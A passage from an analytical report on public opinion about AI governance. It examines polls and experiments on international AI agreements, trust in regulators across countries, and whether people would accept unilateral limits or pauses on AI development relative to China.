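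People may prefer that the UN write an agreement without wanting it to monitor compliance. In the climate experiment, people preferred agreements monitored by an independent commission to those monitored by each national government. But monitoring by the UN or Greenpeace reduced support among respondents who were lukewarm about climate cooperation. Bechtel and Scheve suggest that these respondents expected both organizations to push for deeper emissions cuts than they themselves wanted. An AI agreement might face the same problem if skeptics think the inspectors side with people who want a pause.

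### Who enforces them

Enforcement protects members that comply with an agreement from those that cheat, but it can also be used against your own country. Gallego and colleagues mention both considerations, and their four versions of an agreement range from no enforcement to global enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research by Hoffman and others that found treaties more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

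They report "strong support for some enforcement mechanisms". This could mean that respondents preferred any enforcement to none, or that they liked particular kinds. Without figures, we can't tell whether support kept rising up to the global version or peaked at the multilateral or domestic one, which a negotiator would want to know.

The climate results suggest that support for an agreement peaks at a low penalty for missing the emissions target. A low penalty made an agreement more popular than no penalty, while a medium one lowered support by 2 points and a high one by 5. These penalties were small. By the working paper's formula, the low one comes to about $11 a month for an average American household and the high one to about $43. The low penalty raised support only in France and Germany, and had no clear effect in Britain or the United States.

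How people weighed the two considerations depended on how much they wanted the agreement to succeed. Among strong supporters of climate cooperation, a low penalty raised support by about 4 points and a medium one didn't reduce it. Among the others, the medium penalty lowered support by about 7 points. If people respond to AI agreements in the same way, those who fear the technology will accept tough enforcement, while those who don't will mostly notice the loss of sovereignty. Tough enforcement could then make an agreement more credible to its supporters but lose it the votes it needs from other people.

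Gallego and colleagues compared nationalist with other respondents, but only on overall support, measured as the share of people who supported at least four of the six proposals they rated. This doesn't show whether nationalists would accept an agreement more readily if each country enforced it at home. The chart gives no figures, and the researchers mention only young and highly educated people as groups with somewhat higher support. The measure of support is also unclear, because the slides describe the rating scale as having 5 points in one place and as running from 0 to 10 in another. The chart's scale is marked only up to 50%, so probably no group had much more than half its members supporting four or more proposals.

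### What the agreement covers

Respondents in the AI experiment preferred agreements about user data to a general agreement or one on the most frightening topic. A general agreement might seem more effective because it leaves fewer gaps, and a narrow one might seem more sensible because it deals with the worst danger.

This surprised the researchers because the same respondents had rated seven risks of AI before ranking their worries, and they mentioned weapons and job losses most. Gallego and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may expect rules to work better for privacy than for other problems. That seems plausible, since many countries already have data protection laws and an internet user can picture a company obeying one. It is harder to picture an army giving up a weapon because of a treaty, or a treaty saving jobs. People who worry about enemy drones may also be wary of disarming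 first.

The result seems to clash with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people lean towards international rules most strongly for AI in warfare, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Gallego and colleagues asked people to choose between AI agreements that could differ in subject, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg fixed the subject first. Someone can believe that weapons need international rules more than data does and still pick the data agreement if they can choose only one.

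The six areas and the slides' summary are of little help in judging support for the agreements now under discussion. "General risk" comes closest to a treaty on testing or pausing the most powerful models, but respondents may have taken it to mean anything from bad chatbots to human extinction.

### The missing price

Cost was the most important feature in the climate experiment, but the AI experiment did not include it. A climate agreement that cost 1% of a country's GDP, about $107 a month for an average American household, was 10 points less likely to win than one that cost half as much. As the price rose further, the likelihood kept falling at about the same rate. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* describes a similar conjoint experiment on agreements to vaccinate other countries, with 1,751 American adults in April 2021. Compared with a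 price of $1 per household, a price of $5 lowered support by 7 points and a price of $20 lowered it by 18.

The cost of an AI agreement can't be stated that precisely. It might include more expensive software, slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. But there is some evidence that people react to the idea of such costs. In a separate test with survey data from the same six countries, Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* gave respondents arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government rules. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs reduced support for regulation the most.

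So the people who preferred a broad, enforced, UN-led agreement were choosing among agreements that seemed to be free. They might rank the features the same way if the agreements had costs, since Bechtel and Scheve found that participation and monitoring still mattered when costs varied too. But overall support would probably fall. Changing an agreement's design can recover some of that support. Jordan reports that design changes turned majority rejection of a climate agreement into majority acceptance in three of the four countries, but in the United States they raised support only from 29% to 47%.

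### Polls on a treaty or an agency

Ordinary polls usually describe a single agreement or no specific one. The Fox News question and KPMG's statement that international law should regulate AI are among the vaguer examples. Neither specifies who would join an agreement, who would write and enforce it, or which aspects of AI it would cover.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation put its questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 1,202 adults, recruited from online panels, between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Respondents read about a treaty that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. AI could still find a target and lock onto it, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. Member countries would have to disclose how their weapons use AI and let a UN agency inspect them, and countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to ban lethal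 autonomous weapons too.

Respondents then judged arguments for and against the proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. While 81% found it convincing that fully independent weapons are too risky, 60% found it convincing that countries that refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, would gain an advantage. After rereading the proposal, 74% favored "the US actively working with other nations to create an international treaty" to prohibit the weapons, including 75% of Republicans, 77% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

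At least 34% must therefore have found the argument about cheating convincing and favored the treaty anyway. The proposal also raised the sovereignty problem, in the form of foreign inspections, and people still supported it. On a separate scale of acceptability, 66% rated the treaty above the midpoint and another 18% called it just tolerable, so 84% found it at least tolerable.

The question specifies the treaty's enforcer and scope, but still omits how many countries would join, whether Russia or China would be among them, who would write the text, and what would happen to a country that failed an inspection. Its final sentence is also about working towards a treaty, which is easier to support than ratifying one.

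Support for the weapons treaty had been 81% in 2024, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from a security research center at the same university. The seven-point difference isn't a reliable measure of a change in opinion, because the earlier survey covered 3,610 registered voters and the later one covered all adults. People who aren't registered tend to be less interested in politics. In 2025, support ranged from 69% among people with no more than a high school education to 87% among those with postgraduate degrees, so a change in who answers can affect the total.

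The Program for Public Consultation (2024) also asked voters about the proposal closest to the worldwide authority OpenAI's leaders suggested. An international organization would oversee and regulate all large-scale AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy and weapons. Voters favored American efforts to set one up. The comparison suggests what the organization would cover and how it would enforce rules, but it may mislead. The atomic agency inspects sites and reports violations, while serious punishment is up to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Respondents who imagined a body that could shut down a dangerous project would have been supporting something stronger than the atomic agency.

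Agreements can also differ in how strict their rules are, but none of these questions varied strictness. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, which could mean a national or a worldwide pause. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between required safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. If asked to choose, voters would therefore probably prefer a treaty that set standards to one that banned such systems.

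## Whom people trust to make and keep the rules

People who support safety standards can disagree about who should set them. A voter may want a treaty on testing but expect its officials to write weak tests, or expect China to sign it and then ignore it. Pollsters use the word "trust" for both doubts, and also when they ask whether people would rely on Chinese or American AI. These beliefs are separate, and one may lead a person to favor domestic rules while another leads the same person to favor international ones.

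### Three kinds of trust

Trust in a rule-maker is the expectation that it will make good rules and enforce them. People who think their own government is incompetent, or too close to AI companies, have a reason to prefer an international rule-maker. But most treaties leave enforcement to each country, so the distrusted government would still enforce the rules at home. An international body with its own inspectors would rely less on that government. A treaty can still help, because other governments may protest if one of them breaks it. Distrust can also be a reason to oppose a treaty, since the distrusted government would negotiate it. Some people may prefer an independent agency in their own country.

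Trust in compliance is the expectation that other countries will keep the rules they agree to. Cheating by other countries makes an agreement much less useful, but it has little effect on how well a domestic measure works inside the country that adopts it. Someone who expects cheating might prefer a domestic rule, a treaty with inspections, or no rule at all because a rival could pull ahead. Low trust in compliance therefore weakens the case for a weakly enforced agreement, but it doesn't always strengthen the case for domestic rules.

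Trust in products is the expectation that AI from a particular country is safe to use. A government can deal with unsafe imports by itself. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, note that American technology companies already have to comply with European data protection law, and a country could set conditions for AI products in the same way. But a government can't inspect a system that runs abroad unless the other country agrees, so fear of foreign chatbots is a reason for domestic rules, and fear of another country's military or experimental AI is a reason for international ones.

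### The RAND survey

The three researchers work at RAND, an American policy research institute. In March and April 2025 they surveyed 2,000 US adults through RAND's American Life Panel, which weights answers to match the US population by age, sex, race, education and income.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey in which respondents rated three things from 0 to 10. On the importance of having "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities, 48% gave a 10 and 78% gave at least a 6. On the importance of the United States leading the world in AI, 37% gave a 10, 72% gave at least a 6, and only about 15% gave a rating below the midpoint. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost the same, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% at least a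 6.

The correlation between the last two ratings was only 0.56, although they seem to reflect one attitude. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were hardly more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from how people see China in general and has little to do with AI.

The researchers then asked whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

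The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked something else, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. "None of the above" must therefore have received more than a fifth of all answers. With a fifth or less, the two partnerships would together have had more than 40%, so at least one of them would have been more common.

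Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as meaning no opinion. That is plausible, because the list had no "don't know" option and people who cared less about American leadership were more likely to choose "none of the above". But some of these respondents may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust, or that nobody should operate such systems at all. The survey responses don't distinguish them from people who had never thought about the question.

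The researchers conclude that Americans favor "collaborative" arrangements, a category that includes both multinational and public-private partnerships. But a public-private partnership would normally join the American government with American companies. As the researchers describe it, the government would issue licenses and industry would manage operations. The combined support for the two therefore doesn't show a majority for international control.

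### What concern about China does to the answers

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how people's answers varied with their ratings, generation, income band and sex. They used a multinomial logit, a regression for questions with several answers that have no natural order. For each answer except "none of the above", the model multiplies these variables by coefficients and adds the results to a constant. The total is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing that answer over "none of the above". The difference between two answers' totals is the log odds of choosing one over the other.

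The odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government fall by about 17% for each extra point of concern about China, if everything else in the model stays the same. Each point changes the total by −0.046 for the partnership and by +0.135 for the US government, a difference of −0.181, and e to the power of −0.181 is about 0.83. From the bottom to the top of the scale, the odds fall to about a sixth of their initial value.

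The first coefficient isn't statistically significant, but the second is. There is good evidence that people who worry about China are more likely to choose the US government, and also private firms (+0.108), but not that they are less likely to choose the multinational partnership. The researchers compared every answer with "none of the above", so they didn't test the 17% directly.

The table shows the answers that the published coefficients predict for a woman born between 1965 and 1979 who has a household income of $50,000 to $100,000 and rates both oversight and American leadership at 8.

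| Answer | Concern about China 0 | Concern about China 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 52% | 30% |
| Public-private partnership | 15% | 22% |
| US government | 5% | 17% |
| Private firms | 3% | 9% |
| None of the above | 25% | 22% |

Even at the highest level of concern, this respondent is more likely to choose the multinational partnership than any other single answer. But the probability of choosing one of the three options that would normally keep control in American hands rises from under a quarter to nearly half. If the statistically insignificant coefficient were zero, the probability of choosing the partnership would fall to 40% instead of 30%.

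The finding holds less well among poorer Americans. For a woman born in 1995 or later with a household income under $25,000 and the same two ratings, the US government becomes a more likely choice than the multinational partnership once concern reaches about 5. At a concern level of 10, the government gets 28%, the partnership 11%, and "none of the above" 35%. People with household incomes above $50,000 were much more likely to choose a partnership of either kind.

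Concern about China lowers the odds of choosing the multinational partnership over the US government, but each extra point of importance that people give to oversight raises them by about 10%. Sargent and colleagues say this happens even among people who see AI as a contest between nations, but their model can't show that because it assumes that caring about oversight has the same effect on everyone. The model also leaves out political party. Republicans may be both more worried about China and more willing to trust a government that their own party runs, so some of the apparent effect of concern about China could be an effect of party.

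The question's wording also limits the results. The researchers asked who should "manage and operate" AI because they thought people would find this easier than an abstract question about governance. The answers are therefore better evidence of whom people trust to run AI than of whom they trust to regulate it. A person can want a multinational partnership to run the strongest systems, much as European states jointly run the physics laboratory CERN, and still want Congress to write the rules. Another might trust private firms to run them under a strict treaty.

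### Independent experts

RAND's list had no scientific or expert body, which may be one reason so many people chose "none of the above". Experts usually come first when pollsters include them. In Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* (2026), 71% of Americans trusted independent experts to lead the AI transition, 61% trusted technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom wants independent experts at the center of oversight, but other pollsters report a similar order. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from October, also reports that Americans most trust experts outside government and industry to regulate AI, and the Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked international scientific organizations among the highest.

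*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI. The US military came next with 49%, so people's confidence extended to at least one part of the government.

Technology companies do surprisingly well in the Fathom poll, ahead of federal agencies, although voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll clearly preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Fathom asked about leading a "transition", which sounds like building things, as companies do, while the AI Policy Institute asked about setting standards, which sounds like a job for government.

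People who trust experts could support either domestic or international measures, since an expert body could serve one country or several. Those who distrust politicians could therefore choose a domestic expert body over an international one. Fathom also found that 83% supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI until people understand its risks better, but support dropped sharply if it meant the United States giving up control over its own AI decisions to international coordination. Experts can't fine a company or sign a treaty unless elected officials, the least trusted group in the poll, give them the power.

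### Trust in one's own country and in others

The broadest evidence on whom people trust to regulate AI comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China.

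In most places, people's own country came first or close to it. An outsider led by five points or more only in the first six countries in the table.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% |
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
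| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |

Greeks trusted all three outsiders, even China, more than their own country, but only 38% trusted the EU. Across the nine EU members that Pew surveyed, trust in the EU was about seven points lower for every ten points by which trust in one's own country was lower. In France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden, the two figures were within a point of each other. Where trust in one's own country is low, the EU therefore compares better with it, but fewer people trust the EU.

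Distrust of one's own government does not seem to be the main reason people want international rules. Among the six countries in both Pew's survey and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, those with the least trust did not lean furthest towards international rules. Indians, who trusted their own country most, leaned clearly towards them, while Americans, only 44% of whom trusted theirs, barely leaned at all. Six countries are too few to rule out an effect among individuals, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trust the United Nations more lean slightly more towards international rules.

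Party politics within the United States fits the idea better. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 54% trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Democrats were also the ones who preferred to coordinate with other countries in the Fox News poll. They might prefer this because they distrust the Trump administration or because they were already more internationalist. Repeating the poll under a Democratic president would help test this, since the party gap should shrink if distrust of the administration is the reason. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people, so some of this trust probably changes with elections.

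People who worry more about AI tend to have less trust in those who would regulate it. In Greece, 51% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were more concerned than excited. For trust in the EU, the figures were 62% and 30%. Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 countries when they asked people about their own country. A government can't assume that announcing strict rules will satisfy the people who want them.

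Trust also varies with people's views of populist parties. In Germany, 43% of people with a favorable view of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view. An EU measure would therefore be more divisive than the 71% average suggests.

Pew found that 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but it did not ask whether people expected other countries to keep an agreement. Someone could trust China to control its own companies but not to keep a treaty, or the reverse. People who doubt that countries will comply don't always reject agreements. In the University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, most people found the argument about cheating convincing, but most still favored working towards a treaty, perhaps because it included UN inspections.

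### Newer figures on China and the United States

People's trust in a foreign country to regulate AI depends heavily on their opinion of that country. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. The 2025 figures may no longer hold, because opinions of both powers have changed since.

Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), a survey of 42,151 adults between February and May 2026, found that China has a better image than the United States in most of 36 countries. In Canada, the share of people with a favorable view of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while the share with a favorable view of China rose from 14% to 44%.

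During the same months, Pew repeated its questions about regulating AI in a different set of 12 countries. China had the highest median there, at 43%. Most of the increase from China's 27% in 2025 comes from the choice of countries, because Pew surveyed mostly middle-income countries in 2026, and people there tend to like China more. Among the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey, the medians were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. Compared with those figures, China's 2026 median is only four points higher, and the American one is 15 points lower. The comparison is rough because the countries still differ, but it suggests that the United States has lost more trust than China has gained.

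In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted China, the United States or the EU. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country, while around four in ten or fewer did in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Of the three outside powers, China was the most trusted in five countries, including Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States was the most trusted only in the Philippines.

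### Trust in Chinese and American AI

Countries rank differently on trust in their AI products than on trust in their regulators. In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Nigeria. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought that China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. But when asked whose AI models they trusted, people ranked their own country's first. Japan was the most trusted foreign source, with the United States just behind, and China drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

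Respondents evidently separated trust from technical skill, since few would rank Japan as the leader in AI. They may have been judging privacy, quality or a country's general reputation. Such polls seldom measure trust on safety alone. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), for example, measured whether respondents trusted AI brands "to do the right thing", which could include anything from protecting data to treating workers well.

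Although people preferred home-grown models, many still worried about AI. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked its development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. More than three-quarters also thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. A government can require that by itself, so on this point distrust of foreign AI favors a domestic measure.

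People's stated trust in AI models is a poor predictor of which ones they use. Among non-Americans, 19% said they did not trust an American model, but most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Americans behaved similarly with Chinese products. RAND notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, weeks before 72% of RAND's respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. A government that considers a foreign model dangerous can't count on public distrust to keep people from using it, so it would have to test or restrict the model.

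## Acting alone or only if others act

A government can ban a foreign chatbot without asking anyone's permission. Limits on its own companies are harder to defend, because companies elsewhere can carry on while its own wait. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have made a similar case against strict regulation, as Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, notes. Some people go further and predict that voters would never accept costly limits unless rivals accepted them too. That prediction rests on four premises:

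1. A costly limit slows down the country that adopts it.
2. Rivals without the limit gain from the delay.
3. Citizens care about the rivals' gain.
4. They care about it more than about the harm that the limit would prevent.

If all four premises are true, citizens will reject the limit if it is unilateral but may accept it if it is reciprocal. The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it because someone can worry about China and still worry more about dangerous AI.

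### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation means being willing to contribute to a common good only if others do too. In an experiment published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole received 1.6. The researchers asked each student how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

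A citizen might support AI limits only if other countries adopt them too, because bearing the cost alone seems unfair, because a limit in one country seems futile, or because a rival would pull ahead. The last two reasons can be written as a comparison. Let *s* be the harm a limit prevents if one country acts alone, *S* the harm it prevents if all major countries act, *c* its cost at home and *r* the loss from a rival's gain, all on the same scale. A citizen who weighs only these four quantities accepts the limit if their country acts alone when *s* > *c* + *r*, and accepts it if all major countries act when *S* > *c*.

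With *s* = 4, *S* = 10, *c* = 3 and *r* = 5, the citizen rejects acting alone, because *s* is less than *c* + *r* = 8, but accepts acting together, because *S* is greater than *c*. If *s* rises to 9, the same citizen accepts acting alone, although the rival's gain matters as much as before. Polls that measure only how much people care about China therefore can't show whether they would reject a unilateral limit.

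### What a limit costs and what a rival gains

Some limits slow a country down more than others. A test before release may take weeks, while a ban on superintelligence would end a line of research. Most Americans accept some delay. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

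Many people don't see a slowdown as a loss. In a poll published on October 8, 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Those who think it is too fast may put *c* at zero or below. If so, they would reject a unilateral limit only if they thought it didn't work or helped a rival.

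Whether a rival gains when a country acts alone depends partly on who is ahead. Amodei assumes an American lead when he warns about being overtaken, but few Americans think there is one. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, reported in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% rated them about equal and 33% weren't sure.

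People who think China is ahead might oppose a limit because it would make a bad position worse, or accept one because there is no lead left to lose. Advocates of a pause tend to assume that China is behind. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter argues that China would have the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing. A third of the public is unsure who leads, so many respondents probably get their idea of a limit's downsides from the poll question itself.

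### How much people care about staying ahead

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important that the United States be the world's leader in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. In the Pew Research Center survey, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. In the Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to the Arabic-language El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

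Competition with China ranks low when people rate it alongside other goals. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, according to Fortune. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the center's own page on the poll, lists protecting workers alongside human control as the public's priorities.

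The importance people place on American leadership varies by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners rated it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The figure was 56% for people aged 65 and over and 26% for those under 30.

Wanting to lead doesn't always go with wanting to act alone. It did among Republicans, who also preferred to make AI rules independently of other countries, but not among older voters, who care most about the lead. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports that, in the same poll on AI rules, voters aged 65 and over favored coordinating with other countries by 54% to 45%, while those under 30 split 49% to 50%. The age gap is small enough to be chance, but older voters were clearly no keener than the young to act independently.

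CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it, yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These answers are compatible if China slows down too, so some respondents may support slowing down only on that condition. Others may think that careful American companies can stay ahead anyway, or may never have connected the two questions.

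### Choosing between safety and the lead

Several pollsters have made people choose between safety and staying ahead of rivals. These questions come closest to testing whether people worry more about rivals than about harm, because each assumes that the rival keeps developing AI.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together. Swartz reports that majorities supported stricter rules in two surveys by Change Research, a firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. *AI Polling Memo* (2026) by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation,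 describes a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute. Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico also asked whether people would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, according to the Romanian news site Digi24.

| When and who answered | What they weighed against safety | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, US voters | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a careful approach | Public Citizen |
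| March 2025, 2,299 registered US voters | American companies' global competitiveness | Majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| December 2025, 1,001 registered US voters | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for a careful approach | Fox News |
| April 2026, 2,702 registered US voters | The American lead over China | Majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| September 2026, over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Falling behind other countries | 53% in Canada and Britain accepted falling behind | Digi24 |
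| September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Staying ahead in innovation | 81% put safety first | El Balad |

All six results count against the premise that people care more about rivals than about harm, but many people care about both. Since 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before staying ahead and 69% thought it important to compete with China, at least 50% held both views. Swartz found the same combination in the March 2025 survey, where a majority wanted to maintain the American lead and slow down China's AI development, and a majority wanted stricter rules at home.

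The wording probably inflates some of the margins. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, the careful approach included keeping tools from terrorists and "foreign adversaries", so a voter who worried about China had a reason to choose it. The alternative in the Fox question combined rapid development with staying ahead, so neither option suited voters who wanted to stay ahead at a moderate pace. In the April 2026 survey, stricter rules meant only "potentially" losing the lead, which is easier to accept than a certain loss. Swartz gives no percentages for the two majorities, so they could be narrow or large.

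These pollsters also didn't tell people what a rival would do with its lead. Losing the lead could mean that Americans use Chinese chatbots or that China's army has better cyberweapons. A survey some years ago by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closer to the second possibility. A plurality thought American safety was at greater risk from the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than from rapid AI development at home. Yet only a minority favored rapid development. People can therefore fear a rival's lead more than fast development and still not want to speed up.

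The Canadian and British answers are weaker evidence about attitudes to a race, because a country that isn't in front has less to lose by falling behind. Digi24 notes that the European Union has almost no makers of leading AI models, and that France's Mistral is the strongest contender. Americans have more to lose, and Trump's supporters were the most reluctant group that Digi24 describes. Almost half of those who voted for him in 2024 said the United States should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

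Neil Chilson told Politico that its poll fits the usual pattern of a panic over new technology. He heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group that favors light regulation. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and Chilson expects fear to fade with experience. If so, people's willingness to fall behind would fade too. Fox News polls of American voters don't show fear fading yet. In December 2025, 48% used AI at least monthly, up six points from June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points from two years earlier.

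### Who would pause

A pause is the most drastic limit in these polls, and support for it is less lopsided than support for stricter rules. Public First asked people whether AI is already good enough, so further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the benefits. More people chose the pause in all six countries, with support ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 31% to 40% chose to continue. The margin of error was 2.2 points, according to Irtafax. Neither option fits people who think AI isn't good enough yet but is too dangerous to keep developing.

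Trump voters split 44% for a pause to 40% for continuing, but the margin of error is larger for subgroups, so the difference could easily be chance. Those who wanted a pause but also refused to let the United States fall behind would be conditional cooperators. There may be many such voters or none, because the 44% who wanted a pause and the almost half who refused to let the country fall behind add up to less than 100%.

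The question about a pause also didn't specify who would pause, which matters a great deal in the political argument. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps proposing an enforceable pause with China, and the opponent replies each time that a unilateral pause would be suicidal. Astral Codex Ten adds that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes three advocates as evidence. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal isn't for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the main speaker at a recent round of protests, wants American companies, and then the American and Chinese governments, to commit to pausing if the others do.

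Poll respondents can misunderstand "pause" as the opponent in the dialogue does. Suppose half of them imagine a worldwide pause and the other half a pause in their own country, and 48% say yes. That 48% could come from 60% support for the worldwide pause and 36% for the national one, or from 50% and 46%. The first pair would support the claim that citizens will act only if others do, and the second would refute it.

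Quinnipiac's survey is an exception. Its interviewers asked which of four statements came closest to people's view of what "AI companies in the U.S." should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% to slow down for the same purpose, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed up. So 77% wanted American companies to stop or slow down, and the question didn't make this depend on China. Since 69% also called competition with China important, at least 46% of the sample held both views.

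That is the best evidence that Americans who care about the rivalry would still accept unilateral limits, but the question didn't specify that Chinese companies would carry on, and some respondents may have assumed that they would slow down too. It also didn't specify who would decide on the slowdown, so people could have supported a voluntary decision by the companies and opposed a law.

### Opinion in China

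A reciprocal pause would need China's consent, so Chinese opinion matters too. The most detailed evidence is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024), a study of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. When asked in April 2024 whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, about 35% agreed, 43% disagreed and 21% were neutral or unsure.

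Unlike the Politico question, this one made clear that everyone would pause, so the students who said no weren't objecting to pausing alone. Many probably saw little reason to pause at all, since 80% thought AI would do more good than harm and only 17% agreed that it could threaten the human race. In the notation used earlier, their *S* was small, so knowing that others would pause wasn't enough to persuade them. Support was much higher in American polls from 2023 on a similar six-month pause, at 58% to 61% in a YouGov poll and 51% in one by the research group Rethink Priorities.

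The students were more favorable to cooperation. About 61% disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. The Jamestown Foundation interprets this as a belief that cooperation is necessary. That is the most natural interpretation, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed. The statement also doesn't mention limits on AI development, so students could have disagreed with it and still wanted the two countries to share research and continue at full speed.

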